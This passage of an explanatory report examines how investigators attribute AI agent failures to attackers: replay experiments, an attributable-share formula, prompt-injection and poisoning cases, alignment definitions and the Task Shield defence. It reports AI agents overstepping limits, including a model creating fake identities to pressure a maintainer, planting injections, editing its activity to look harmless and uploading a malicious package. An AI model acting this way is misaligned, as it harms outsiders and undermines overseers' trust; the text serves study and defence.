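An attacker signs in with a user's stolen password and tells the agent to forward the personnel file. The request comes through the channel the agent is supposed to obey, so it isn't third-party content. An agent that refused it would also have to refuse the same request from the real user. If the request is an ordinary one, the attack almost fully excuses the model, and we learn almost nothing from the failure about how well the model resists manipulation. Responsibility falls instead on whoever was supposed to protect the password and check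 the login.

Merely claiming to be the user in a message belongs with the tailored deceptions, because a system that checked logins properly would have exposed the false name. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents cases of identity spoofing, in which somebody pretends to be a person the agent should obey, and concludes that today's agents lack the verifiable identity and reliable authentication on which accountability depends.

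The forged click in Claude for Chrome falls between spoofing and theft. The attack excuses the model as much as a stolen password would, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic, because software can check whether a click is real. The Next Web reports that Manifold told Anthropic about the flaw in May 2026 and that the attack still worked eight releases later.

A stolen password does not excuse every design either. If one typed sentence can get an agent to empty an account for the first time, at three in the morning, the agent is badly designed even if the password was correct. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, but a thief signed in as the user can give that approval too, unless the request goes to a separate device.

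## Working out what an attacker contributed to a failure

Suppose a company's email agent sends a personnel file to a stranger, and someone then finds a hostile message in its inbox. The message may have caused the failure, or the agent may have been liable to send files to strangers anyway. An investigator can restore the agent to its state that morning and rerun the day with and without the message, which would be impossible after a human mistake.

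### Replaying the episode

The investigator restores the prompt, files and tools that the agent had at the start, then runs the episode many times with the hostile text and the same number of times without it. A single run of each would prove little, because a model's output is partly random. Anthropic found an example of this in its September 2026 study of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one incident, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays.

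Let p1 be the proportion of runs that end in harm with the hostile text, and p0 the proportion without it. The *attributable share* is the part of the harm that the text accounts for:

(p1 − p0) / p1

In an invented example, harm follows in 40 of 1,000 runs with the text and in 2 of 1,000 without it. Then p1 is 4%, p0 is 0.2%, and the share is 3.8 / 4, or 95%. About 38 of the 40 harmful runs would have ended harmlessly without the text. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate what share of lung cancer among smokers is due to smoking.

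Because the estimate rests on only two failures, the true failure rate without the text could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%, which would put the share between 82% and 99%. The share describes a set of runs, but it also implies a 95% chance that the text made the difference in the one episode that did the damage. That chance is slightly higher if the text sometimes keeps the agent from harm it would otherwise have done.

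The contribution attributed to an attacker depends on what the investigator removes for comparison. In the tests by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, Llama 3.3 sent unauthorised emails in 54.0% of cases when a message falsely claimed permission and in 49.8% when it did not. By the formula, the false claim accounts for 8% of the emails sent when it was present. Both versions contained the rest of the message, so this figure measures the effect of the false claim alone. To measure the attacker's full contribution, the investigator has to remove everything the attacker wrote.

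The investigator can also vary the strength of the text, for example from a mild suggestion to a firm request to an order with a false claim of authority. If harm rises with each step, the text is probably driving it. Ye and colleagues saw such a rise, from 2% to 70%, as the wording around a planted command registered more strongly as a user's. If harm stays level, the agent might have caused it without the text, or the mildest version may already have been enough. The runs with no hostile text distinguish these two cases.

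### Why 95% does not clear the agent

Shares of this kind do not have to add up to 100%, so a 95% share for the attacker does not mean that the agent's share is 5%. Suppose the investigator gives the same hostile message to a second model, and only one run in 1,000 ends in harm. By the same formula, the choice of model accounts for 97.5% of the harm. Both figures are correct, because most of the harmful runs needed both the message and a model that would act on it.

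The share also hides how often the agent fails. The figures below are invented too.

| Agent | Harmful runs per 1,000 with the text | Harmful runs per 1,000 without it | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually resists the message | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| Always obeys the message | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Hardly ever fails | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Often does harm unprompted | 600 | 500 | 17% |

An agent that obeys every time gets the same share as one that resists 96% of the time, and the safest agent gets the highest share. The investigator can use the formula to determine what caused the harm. To decide whether the agent was defective, they need the two rates themselves and some idea of what rate is acceptable for the job. Whether the cause excuses anybody is a separate question.

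### Finding the attacker's part

Removing the attacker's words is easy if they are all in the prompt. In two of the four July 2026 findings that The Next Web reported, researchers played an attacker who acts while the agent is in use. Removing the attacker's contribution is not quite that simple in either case.

In one case, an email planted a false memory that kept steering the agent in later sessions. If the harm comes a week later, an investigator who replays only the session where it occurred will find no hostile email to remove. Harm will then be equally common in every version of the replay, so the estimate of the attacker's share will be zero, and the attacker's work will look like the agent's own tendency. The investigator has to start the replay before the email arrived or run it with the memory wiped.

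A forged click made Claude for Chrome read the user's mail. Removing the click would stop the behaviour, but that would show only that the click caused it. Replacing the forged click with a real one is more informative. If the model does the same thing in both cases, the fault lies in the software around it.

In the third finding, the attacker had finished before the agent started work. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep spent about an hour and less than £75 poisoning an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The model then wrote insecure code even for requests unlike its tainted training examples. Editing the prompt would not reveal the poisoning, so an investigator would need to compare the model with a clean copy.

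The last of the four involved no attacker. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link assistants to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, which models use to decide when to call a tool. An investigator who replays an episode a month later may therefore be testing a different system. If the agent now behaves well, the cause could be a vendor's edit rather than the removal of the hostile text. An investigator can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the tool descriptions and using it for both replays, with and without the hostile text.

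### An attack without a manipulator

Sometimes there is no hostile text to remove. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. The agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

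In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted prompt injections for other people's coding assistants, so the agent was itself the attacker. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

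AISI describes no outsider manipulating the agent and says nobody had told it to deceive. However, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those later agents did read outside text, though another agent had written it in pursuit of the same task.

Another possible cause was that AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve them within the rules. But in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Willison held AISI responsible, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies".

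One possible defence of Mythos 5 was that it had mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October follow-up, tested this by replay. The researchers stopped the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and condensed its work so far into a summary, as a harness does during a long task. They first removed words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people as part of the exercise. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real.

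The agent continued from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, while a program without internet access simulated its tools' responses. The researchers did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every run, either preparing a harmful action or attempting one. The researchers then added a section to the summary under a heading that instructed it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

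The attributable-share formula works for a missing warning as well as for a hostile text. The model attacked in all 25 runs without an explicit ban and in 3 of 25 with one, so the share attributable to the missing ban is 88%. A ban would therefore have prevented most of these attacks, but its absence does little to excuse the model, which could already identify the attack as harmful to a stranger.

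The AISI replay begins when the agent is already well into its attack, so an agent starting afresh might behave better than the replay suggests. Anthropic found in its own incidents that a reminder of the task's limits made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing in the prompt, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. The replay also kept the hacking filters off throughout, so it doesn't show how much their absence contributed.

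### Trying other models

If one model fails on an input and another does not, the input didn't make failure inevitable. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the replay with other models, and six of the seven in their main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The team also wrote 100 new simulated hacking exercises in which an agent might have an incentive to attack an outsider, and gave them to eight models.

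| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
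| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because it found no workable way to do so, and it might attack if that were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low.

A model may also do well because it has recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not carry over to a real network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved through training or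 through awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better alignment. Either way, the comparison shows that not every capable model would have behaved as Mythos 5 did in the same situation.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and most investigators read it first, but it can mislead them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported on three of the four incidents in its study. In each of the three, the prompt had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated, so Anthropic concluded that the model had attacked real targets by mistake.

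In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have relied only on the model's stated beliefs. It had since shown each tool result from the episode, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the episode, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted incoming evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. The evidence was good enough for the model to recognize real systems, but it rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

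Anthropic also edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the proportion of runs in which the model said it was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%, but the proportion in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped the model from uploading by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

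A model's reasoning is still worth reading because it suggests what to test. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, though many human programmers keep such a file. They listed 15 bad arguments of this kind in the models' answers about the maintainer. All 15 favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which also allowed the attack to continue, whereas random errors would have pointed both ways.

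Questioning the agent partway through has similar limits. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. The wording of the question also affects the result. In the AISI replay, six models showed a clear gap between words and actions when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but only three did when asked whether the maintainer was real.

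Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity to avoid relying on the model's own account. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the internal activity showed some sign that it considered them real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool that translates the activity into words can produce false statements.

### Comparing the push with the deviation

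An investigator who cannot replay an episode can compare what the hostile text asked for with what the agent did. For example, a web page might invite visiting agents to contact a project's maintainer. If an agent sends the maintainer a polite message, the page explains everything it did. If the agent also invents three people and has them harass the maintainer, the page explains the contact but not the harassment. In the main AISI case, nothing pushed the agent to deviate, yet it deviated very far, which suggests that the cause was the agent or its set-up.

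This comparison is rough because neither quantity has a unit. A short, odd phrase found by a long automated search can affect an agent much more than a page of ordinary persuasion. Position also matters, and with Anthropic's reminders, the same sentence was more than twice as effective at the end of the prompt as three turns earlier. A mismatch between push and deviation is therefore a reason to investigate the agent more closely, but it doesn't prove the agent was at fault.

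### Mistakes in each direction

An investigator who finds an attacker may stop looking for other causes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Suppose a stranger had also left a comment on the software project urging AI agents to submit code, and the rate had been 30%. The comment would account for only about 9 of those 30 percentage points, and a developer who blocked it and did nothing else would leave the other 21 in place.

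The opposite mistake is to infer bad goals from an action that made sense given a lie. Judged only by its actions, an agent that sends an employee's details to a fake compliance service looks indifferent to privacy. Investigators can check this by correcting the agent's false belief and replaying the scenario. If the agent no longer sends the details once it learns that the service is fake, the lie was the main cause of the failure.

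The same test gave a different result for another of Anthropic's incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, and the prompt had not said which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5, by contrast, had falsely stated that the internet was simulated, and signs that the internet was real had not changed its behaviour. Opus 4.7 was still reckless, because it almost never checked its assumption, but a developer who concluded that it wanted to harm companies would be trying to fix the wrong problem.

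That conclusion would go too far even for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents of a goal beyond the assigned task, and Järviniemi and colleagues also think Mythos 5's reasoning was probably biased towards finishing its work. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete a task. If so, this tendency partly caused the false belief, and the belief can't independently excuse it. The evidence that training had this effect is indirect. Anthropic, which can see the training data, found examples of biased reasoning there but no increase as training went on.

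## Whether manipulation resistance is part of alignment

Replaying an episode can show that a hostile text caused a failure and that the model was too easy to manipulate, but it doesn't show what kind of defect that is. A developer could treat it as an ordinary security hole, or as a sign that the agent never quite had the goals its principals thought they had given it. Researchers call an AI system *aligned* when its goals match what people want from it, but they disagree about how much alignment requires.

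### Two definitions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the narrow definition in 2018. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he restated it as "intent alignment", meaning that a system is "trying to do what we want it to do". *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines the term in almost the same words.

An agent can be aligned in this sense and still fail. For example, an agent trying to please its user might book a hotel without knowing that it is next to a building site. The definition separates giving an agent the right aim from making it good at achieving that aim, which is useful because the two tasks may need different methods.

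Under the broad definition, an agent is aligned only if it reliably tries to do what its principals want across the range of inputs it will meet. People switch between the two definitions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from the narrow one, but later remark that a model nobody could jailbreak would count as aligned "at least in this respect". Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, a note on research he wanted to fund, describes alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests", which goes beyond even the broad definition because it concerns results as well as aims.

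On the broad definition, manipulation resistance is part of alignment. A company's agents will encounter hostile text, and an agent that such text can divert to another task does not reliably keep trying to do what its principals want, so it is to that extent misaligned. But an opponent can reject the broad definition and accept only the narrow one, which does not specify how long the agent has to keep trying, or in what conditions. An agent that serves its user until a stranger redirects it might count as aligned up to that point. Someone who accepts only the narrow definition therefore needs a reason to think that something was wrong with the agent's goal before the stranger intervened.

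### Two agents with the same record

Two hypothetical travel-booking agents spend a year reading only web pages without malicious instructions, and they behave identically. Then somebody adds an instruction to an airline's page for any visiting agent to drop its task and write a review of a casino. One agent keeps looking for a ticket, while the other writes the review. The second agent would have done the same on any day of that year if it had read such an instruction.

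When the pliable agent searched for a cheap ticket for its user in June, it may have been doing what the user wanted, or it may have been following the latest instruction in its prompt. All the instructions that year came from the user, so the agent would have behaved the same way in either case, and no amount of testing on clean pages could distinguish the two.

The two agents differ in what they would have done in other circumstances. Having a goal includes being ready to adjust when something gets in the way. Both agents looked for another flight when one was full, but only the steady agent was ready to adjust when the obstacle was a manipulative sentence.

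A defender of the narrow view can answer that people can be manipulated too. A hypnotist might get a loyal employee to hand over the keys, and nobody would conclude that the employee had never cared about the job. But hypnosis, at least as popularly imagined, bypasses the way a person normally forms intentions. The pliable agent normally takes up a task by reading an instruction and carrying it out, and the airline's page influenced it in the same way. A closer comparison is an employee who does whatever his last visitor asked. He works perfectly on days without visitors, but few employers would say that he was devoted to the job and merely lacked the skill of ignoring visitors.

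An agent would abandon almost any goal under some conditions, so a judgment about its goals depends on which conditions count. We call a climbing rope strong although it would burn in a furnace, because climbers do not take ropes into furnaces. Similarly, an agent's response to hostile text is better evidence of its goals if such text is a normal part of its operating environment than if it is rare. The argument from the narrow definition therefore depends on how ordinary hostile text is, as does the argument from the broad one.

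The verdict is also a matter of degree, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hold that alignment itself is. An agent that any crude order can divert holds its goal very weakly, while one that yields only to a strange phrase found by a long automated search holds its goal firmly, though not perfectly. Real agents fall between these extremes. Claude Fable 5.1, which gave way to about one attempt in a thousand on Gray Swan's benchmark, is much closer to the second.

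We can't predict from a clean record what the pliable agent will do when it matters. This is true even if language models have no goals at all, as some people think, though those people will find the question about June meaningless.

### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about who is speaking

The thought experiment is about an agent whose task has been replaced. An agent that believes a false promise of a refund is still doing its original task of finding the cheapest ticket. Its mistake isn't evidence of a defect in its goals, however much it costs the user, and the agent needs better ways to check claims.

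Mistaken identity is harder to classify. The pliable agent may have taken the sentence on the airline's page for an instruction from its user. If so, it was trying to do what its user wanted and was wrong only about what the user had said. This defence gets some support from Ye and colleagues, who found that models represent text that sounds like a user's request much as they represent a real one. A large share of prompt injections might then be cases of false belief after all, with the agent wrong about who is speaking.

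Researchers could test the defence with a replay in which they tell the agent that the sentence comes from an unknown website. If the agent still obeys, the defence fails.

An agent may pass this test and still hardly have the goal of doing what its user wants, because having that goal requires being able to tell the user apart from other sources of text. If an agent believes a forged quotation that would fool a careful reader, it has made an honest mistake. But an agent that treats every instruction it reads as coming from its user is, in practice, trying to follow instructions from anyone.

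| Effect of the hostile text | What the agent then tries to do | Defect of goals on the narrow view? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an order that the agent recognises as a stranger's | What the stranger wants | Yes |
| Passes for an instruction from the user | What it thinks the user wants | Depends on how little it took to fool the agent |
| Supplies a false fact | What the user wants | No |

Under Christiano's phrase about advancing human interests, all three rows would be alignment failures, and so would every honest mistake. That makes the thesis easy to prove, but only because alignment then means little more than reliability.

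On the narrow view, alignment includes only part of manipulation resistance, and that part may be the easier one to achieve. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a filter stopped most orders but let through most false claims. A developer who fixed every flaw in an agent's goals would still have to deal with those claims.

### Robustness as competence

Some people would treat manipulation resistance as a matter of competence. They think an agent that falls for an attack has misunderstood something, and that calling it misaligned confuses incompetence with disloyalty. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) presents this view with some sympathy. It observes that most adversarial inputs known at the time "feel more like incompetence", because the system misunderstands something basic about the world. On this view, systems that make such mistakes seem unlikely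 to endanger humanity by themselves, and the mistakes might disappear once systems are truly intelligent.

FAR.AI doubts that last hope, citing evidence from the board game Go. Its researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacking program won 97% of its games. A later version still won 76% when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although KataGo needs only about 2,000 to play far above human level. The researchers chose Go because they expected programs built solely to beat an opponent to be unusually hard to exploit.

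In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, more capable language models were only slightly more resistant to manipulation, if at all. Greater ability evidently does not automatically make a model more resistant, though resistance could still be an ability itself.

The Go result also shows where the competence view is right. KataGo was still playing to win, an aim its programmers had fixed, but it misjudged the board, much as a shopping agent misjudges a fake refund. An attacker can also change the aim of an agent built on a language model, because the agent's task is text in the same prompt as the hostile page.

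Greater competence should help an agent see through false claims, but if an attacker does replace its task, a more competent agent will carry out the new one better. *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* proposes the name "AI hijacking" partly because an agent whose goal has been hijacked works out for itself how to use its access to do damage.

A failure of competence can also be a failure of goals. A bodyguard who cannot tell his client from a stranger is incompetent, but it would also be odd to say that he is guarding the client. An easily manipulated agent similarly cannot tell whose instructions count, and without that ability little is left of its goal of serving its user.

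### Exploitable agents and exploitable graders

FAR.AI distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it. It is more worried about exploitable helpers than about an aligned main system that attackers can exploit, which it argues "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if the system can improve itself and repair the weakness.

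A common helper is a reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate an answer. Developers then train the main system to give answers that the reward model rates highly. If the reward model overrates certain answers, training will push the main system toward them. FAR.AI reports that reward models have given high scores to gibberish, and that developers have to penalise the main system for straying too far from its starting point. The main system can therefore become misaligned without any outside attack. FAR.AI subjectively rates this risk as high when a helper supplies the training signal, and lower when it only audits the finished system.

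Manipulation resistance would then matter a great deal to alignment without being part of it. A grader that resists manipulation would help align the system it grades, while an email agent's vulnerability to hostile messages would be a lesser problem.

The answer depends largely on what "danger" means. FAR.AI is concerned with catastrophe, and it would call the problem of adversarial robustness solved even if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into handing over 10% more in a trade. It would also tolerate attackers who temporarily diverted most of a system's resources, provided they did no lasting harm and eventually ran out of tricks. By that standard, the theft of one company's personnel records barely counts as a failure, though the company will disagree.

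FAR.AI also limits the claim. It puts the probability that nobody ever solves the problem at 35%, and accepts that good intentions would then not be enough, because states or misaligned AI systems could trick a well-meaning system into acting against people's interests. An exploitable system might also be unable to restrain such attackers.

The line between main systems and helpers has blurred since 2023. Anthropic sells Claude models as agents and also uses them to examine new ones. When it audited Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, Mythos 5 helped run the test conversations and then judged them. A weakness in such a model can harm a customer and also distort the assessment of its successor. Irrelevant information can sway a judge. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. This was not an attack, but an attacker may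 be able to exploit the same kind of bias by choosing how a transcript is labeled.

### Safety as a property of the setting

A broader objection is that the whole debate wrongly treats safety as a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment. The model that writes the email never sees the linked page or the attached file, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

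They find the same pattern in disinformation, where an adversary can have a model summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context separately. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming mail. If this reasoning also applied to manipulated agents, resistance would be a property of the whole system, and it would make little sense to treat it as part of a model's alignment.

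Narayanan and Kapoor do not take their argument that far. Their essay is mainly about people who misuse a model without breaking its safeguards. They describe prompt injection as a different type of failure, and think their argument applies to many failures of other types, "though less strongly". They also deny that aligning models is useless. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

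Their reason for the claim shows how far it applies to agents. A model cannot judge a phishing email because it lacks the necessary information. An agent has more information when it reads an airline's page and finds an instruction to write a casino review. Its prompt contains both the user's request and the page, which is enough to conclude that it shouldn't follow the instruction. If it writes the review anyway, the fault is at least partly in the model.

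The refund email that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian imagined is the opposite case, because no improvement in the model will help an agent that cannot check whether the refund was approved. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies almost entirely to false claims like this.

Anthropic's own results lend them some further support. When customers use Fable 5.1, classifiers pass some requests to older models. Anthropic found that this combination scored slightly lower on alignment than Fable 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that the newer one would have refused. Even an alignment score can therefore describe a whole system. But the score changed because a different model was answering, so the choice of model still matters.

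### Loyal agents with bad owners

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise a different worry, that alignment itself may be dangerous. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system better than people at practically every kind of intellectual work, though they think current systems might have a milder version of the problem.

Suppose an AI system is aligned with the goals of one group and gives no weight to the wishes of anyone else. Its members can then use it against outsiders. A misaligned system might also be dangerous, but it would be hard to misuse because nobody could rely on it to carry out a plan. Alignment would therefore reduce the risk that the system seizes power but increase the risk that the group uses it to seize power.

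Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the matter "necessarily speculative". Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model more helpful and easier to steer, but it works just as well for an owner with bad intentions, who can use it to overwrite the goals a more careful developer instilled. They do not think this risk follows from the definition of alignment, because a model could be aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, which would leave no one outside the group.

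Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat robustness as a partial exception to this worry, so the worry may apply less to manipulation resistance even if that is part of alignment. They see no equally direct path from robustness research to a misuse catastrophe, because the research aims to make a system's behaviour more stable without choosing what that behaviour should be. Robustness could also prevent one kind of misuse by stopping users from talking a model out of its rules. Among the outcomes they fear is a system that follows instructions well enough to be useful to a criminal but resists misuse too weakly to refuse one. More resistance would make such a system less likely.

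They add in a footnote that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system, so if its developers had chosen its goals badly, the mistake would be permanent. This would be a serious objection to an agent that ignored everybody, but manipulation resistance only means holding to the principals' goals against outsiders. A user who says "never mind the flight, find me a train" should still get a train. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment *dynamic* when a system's goals follow changes in what its principals want, and *static* when they match only what the principals want now. A manipulation-resistant agent needs dynamic alignment and a sound way of telling who its principals are.

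Their reassurance about robustness is still a little too strong for agents that read the web. Site operators wrote most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their crawl, often to keep unwanted programs from collecting their text. An agent that resists third-party instructions will ignore these notices whether it works for a librarian or for someone collecting addresses for a fraud. Resistance shifts control of an agent from the people whose pages it reads to its owner, which usually benefits the owner but does not always benefit everyone else.

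### Where Anthropic files the problem

When Anthropic reports on a new model, its classification of these failures does not neatly match either definition. Its system card for Fable 5.1 reports prompt injection tests in a chapter called "Agentic safety", separately from the "Alignment assessment". The July card for Claude Opus 5 did the same. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the contents of the November card, which show the same arrangement.

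The alignment assessment nevertheless covers several kinds of manipulation. It includes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions per model, in which one AI model puts the new model into a simulated situation and another scores its behaviour. Among the things that Anthropic scores there are:

- cooperation with people who want to misuse the model, which Anthropic called "misuse robustness" in its card for Claude Sonnet 5
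- "accepting unverifiable authorization", meaning that the model treats a claim of permission it cannot check as though it had checked it, and then does something it would otherwise decline
- cooperation with a message, supposedly from another AI, asking for help to undermine a safety measure or to copy the model to an unauthorised server
- bad behaviour after the tester has planted harmful turns in the conversation, written as though the model had produced them.

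The division may reflect what Anthropic was testing. It ran the injection tests on Fable 5.1 with its classifiers, because that is the version most users will experience. The alignment assessment centres on Mythos 5.1, the model itself, and mostly leaves aside the safeguards around it. Anthropic thus appears to treat injection as a question of how well it has secured a product, and alignment as a question of what a model is inclined to do. The sender does not explain the division, because a message from another AI is third-party content just as a hostile web page is. Misuse does not explain it either, since the chapter on agentic safety also tests whether agents refuse malicious requests.

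Models that did better on the injection tests did not always do better on the alignment audit. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark better than Opus 5, yet the same model in its Mythos configuration was more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept unverifiable authorization. Sonnet 5 withstood the stronger version of Shade better than Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, but it scored worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 for misaligned behaviour overall. A single underlying trait would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The comparison is loose, because the injection tests used older models in place of some of the newer ones and the audit covers dozens of behaviours unrelated to manipulation. Still, it suggests that neither score can substitute for the other.

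Anthropic already has a term that would let it count injection under alignment. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, it assesses the risks from "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment separately. Taken at face value, "context-dependent" describes the pliable agent well, since its goals go wrong only when a certain kind of text is present. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

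For now, the tests of what a stranger's email can make Fable 5.1 do are in the chapter before the one on alignment. The alignment chapter covers what the model will do for a user who falsely claims to have permission, so a company that wants to know whether the model can safely have access to its mailbox won't find the answer there.

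## When an agent should act on text it finds

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions written by someone other than the user, such as installing a program from its setup guide, completing a form, or doing the tasks listed in a colleague's email. An agent that ignored every instruction in third-party content would be immune to planted commands, but it couldn't do any of these tasks.

### Judging what an instruction is for

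Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentDyn*, a test of agents and their defences, that most instructions agents find are harmless and many are necessary. Their example is a checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first. An agent that ignores this instruction can't buy anything. But the same sentence might be a trap in a customer's review, so the agent also has to consider who could have written it.

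An agent needs to judge whether an embedded instruction serves the task its principal set, and it cannot do this from the text alone. Replying to the paired emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote was wrong when the user wanted only a summary, but right when the user had asked the agent to confirm receipt of documents. A filter that checks the email without the user's request cannot give the right result in both cases.

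An agent also cannot identify hostile text by checking whether the text changed its behaviour, because legitimate evidence changes behaviour too (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

Training a model to disregard embedded instructions can make it worse at reporting them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections written by people, and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the injections. Llama 3.3 flagged 89.8% of them, but the version trained against injections flagged only 54.6%.

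### Task Shield

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose checking everything against the user's goals instead of looking for text that seems harmful. Their program, Task Shield, works alongside the agent and uses a language model to make these checks.

1. It extracts every instruction from the user's messages, including implied ones, and stores them as the user's goals.
2. When a tool returns text, it extracts the instructions in that text and notes which tool they came from.
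3. It scores each instruction against each goal, from 0 for no contribution to 1 for a direct contribution.
4. If an instruction scores 0 against every goal, Task Shield passes the tool's output to the agent with a warning and a reminder of what the user wanted.
5. It checks the agent's own replies and tool calls in the same way, and blocks any call that contributes to none of the goals.

Under this rule, an instruction is misaligned when its scores against all the goals sum to 0.

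Suppose a user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day. In one research example, the agent's call to the calendar scores 0.9, while a request planted in the calendar to email some text to an outsider scores 0. The scores are graded because yes-or-no judgments had sometimes blocked useful preparation. For example, checking which meeting rooms are free does not book a room, but the agent has to check before it can book one.

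Feiran Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table gives the results for GPT-4o against the strongest of three fixed attacks.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 84.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
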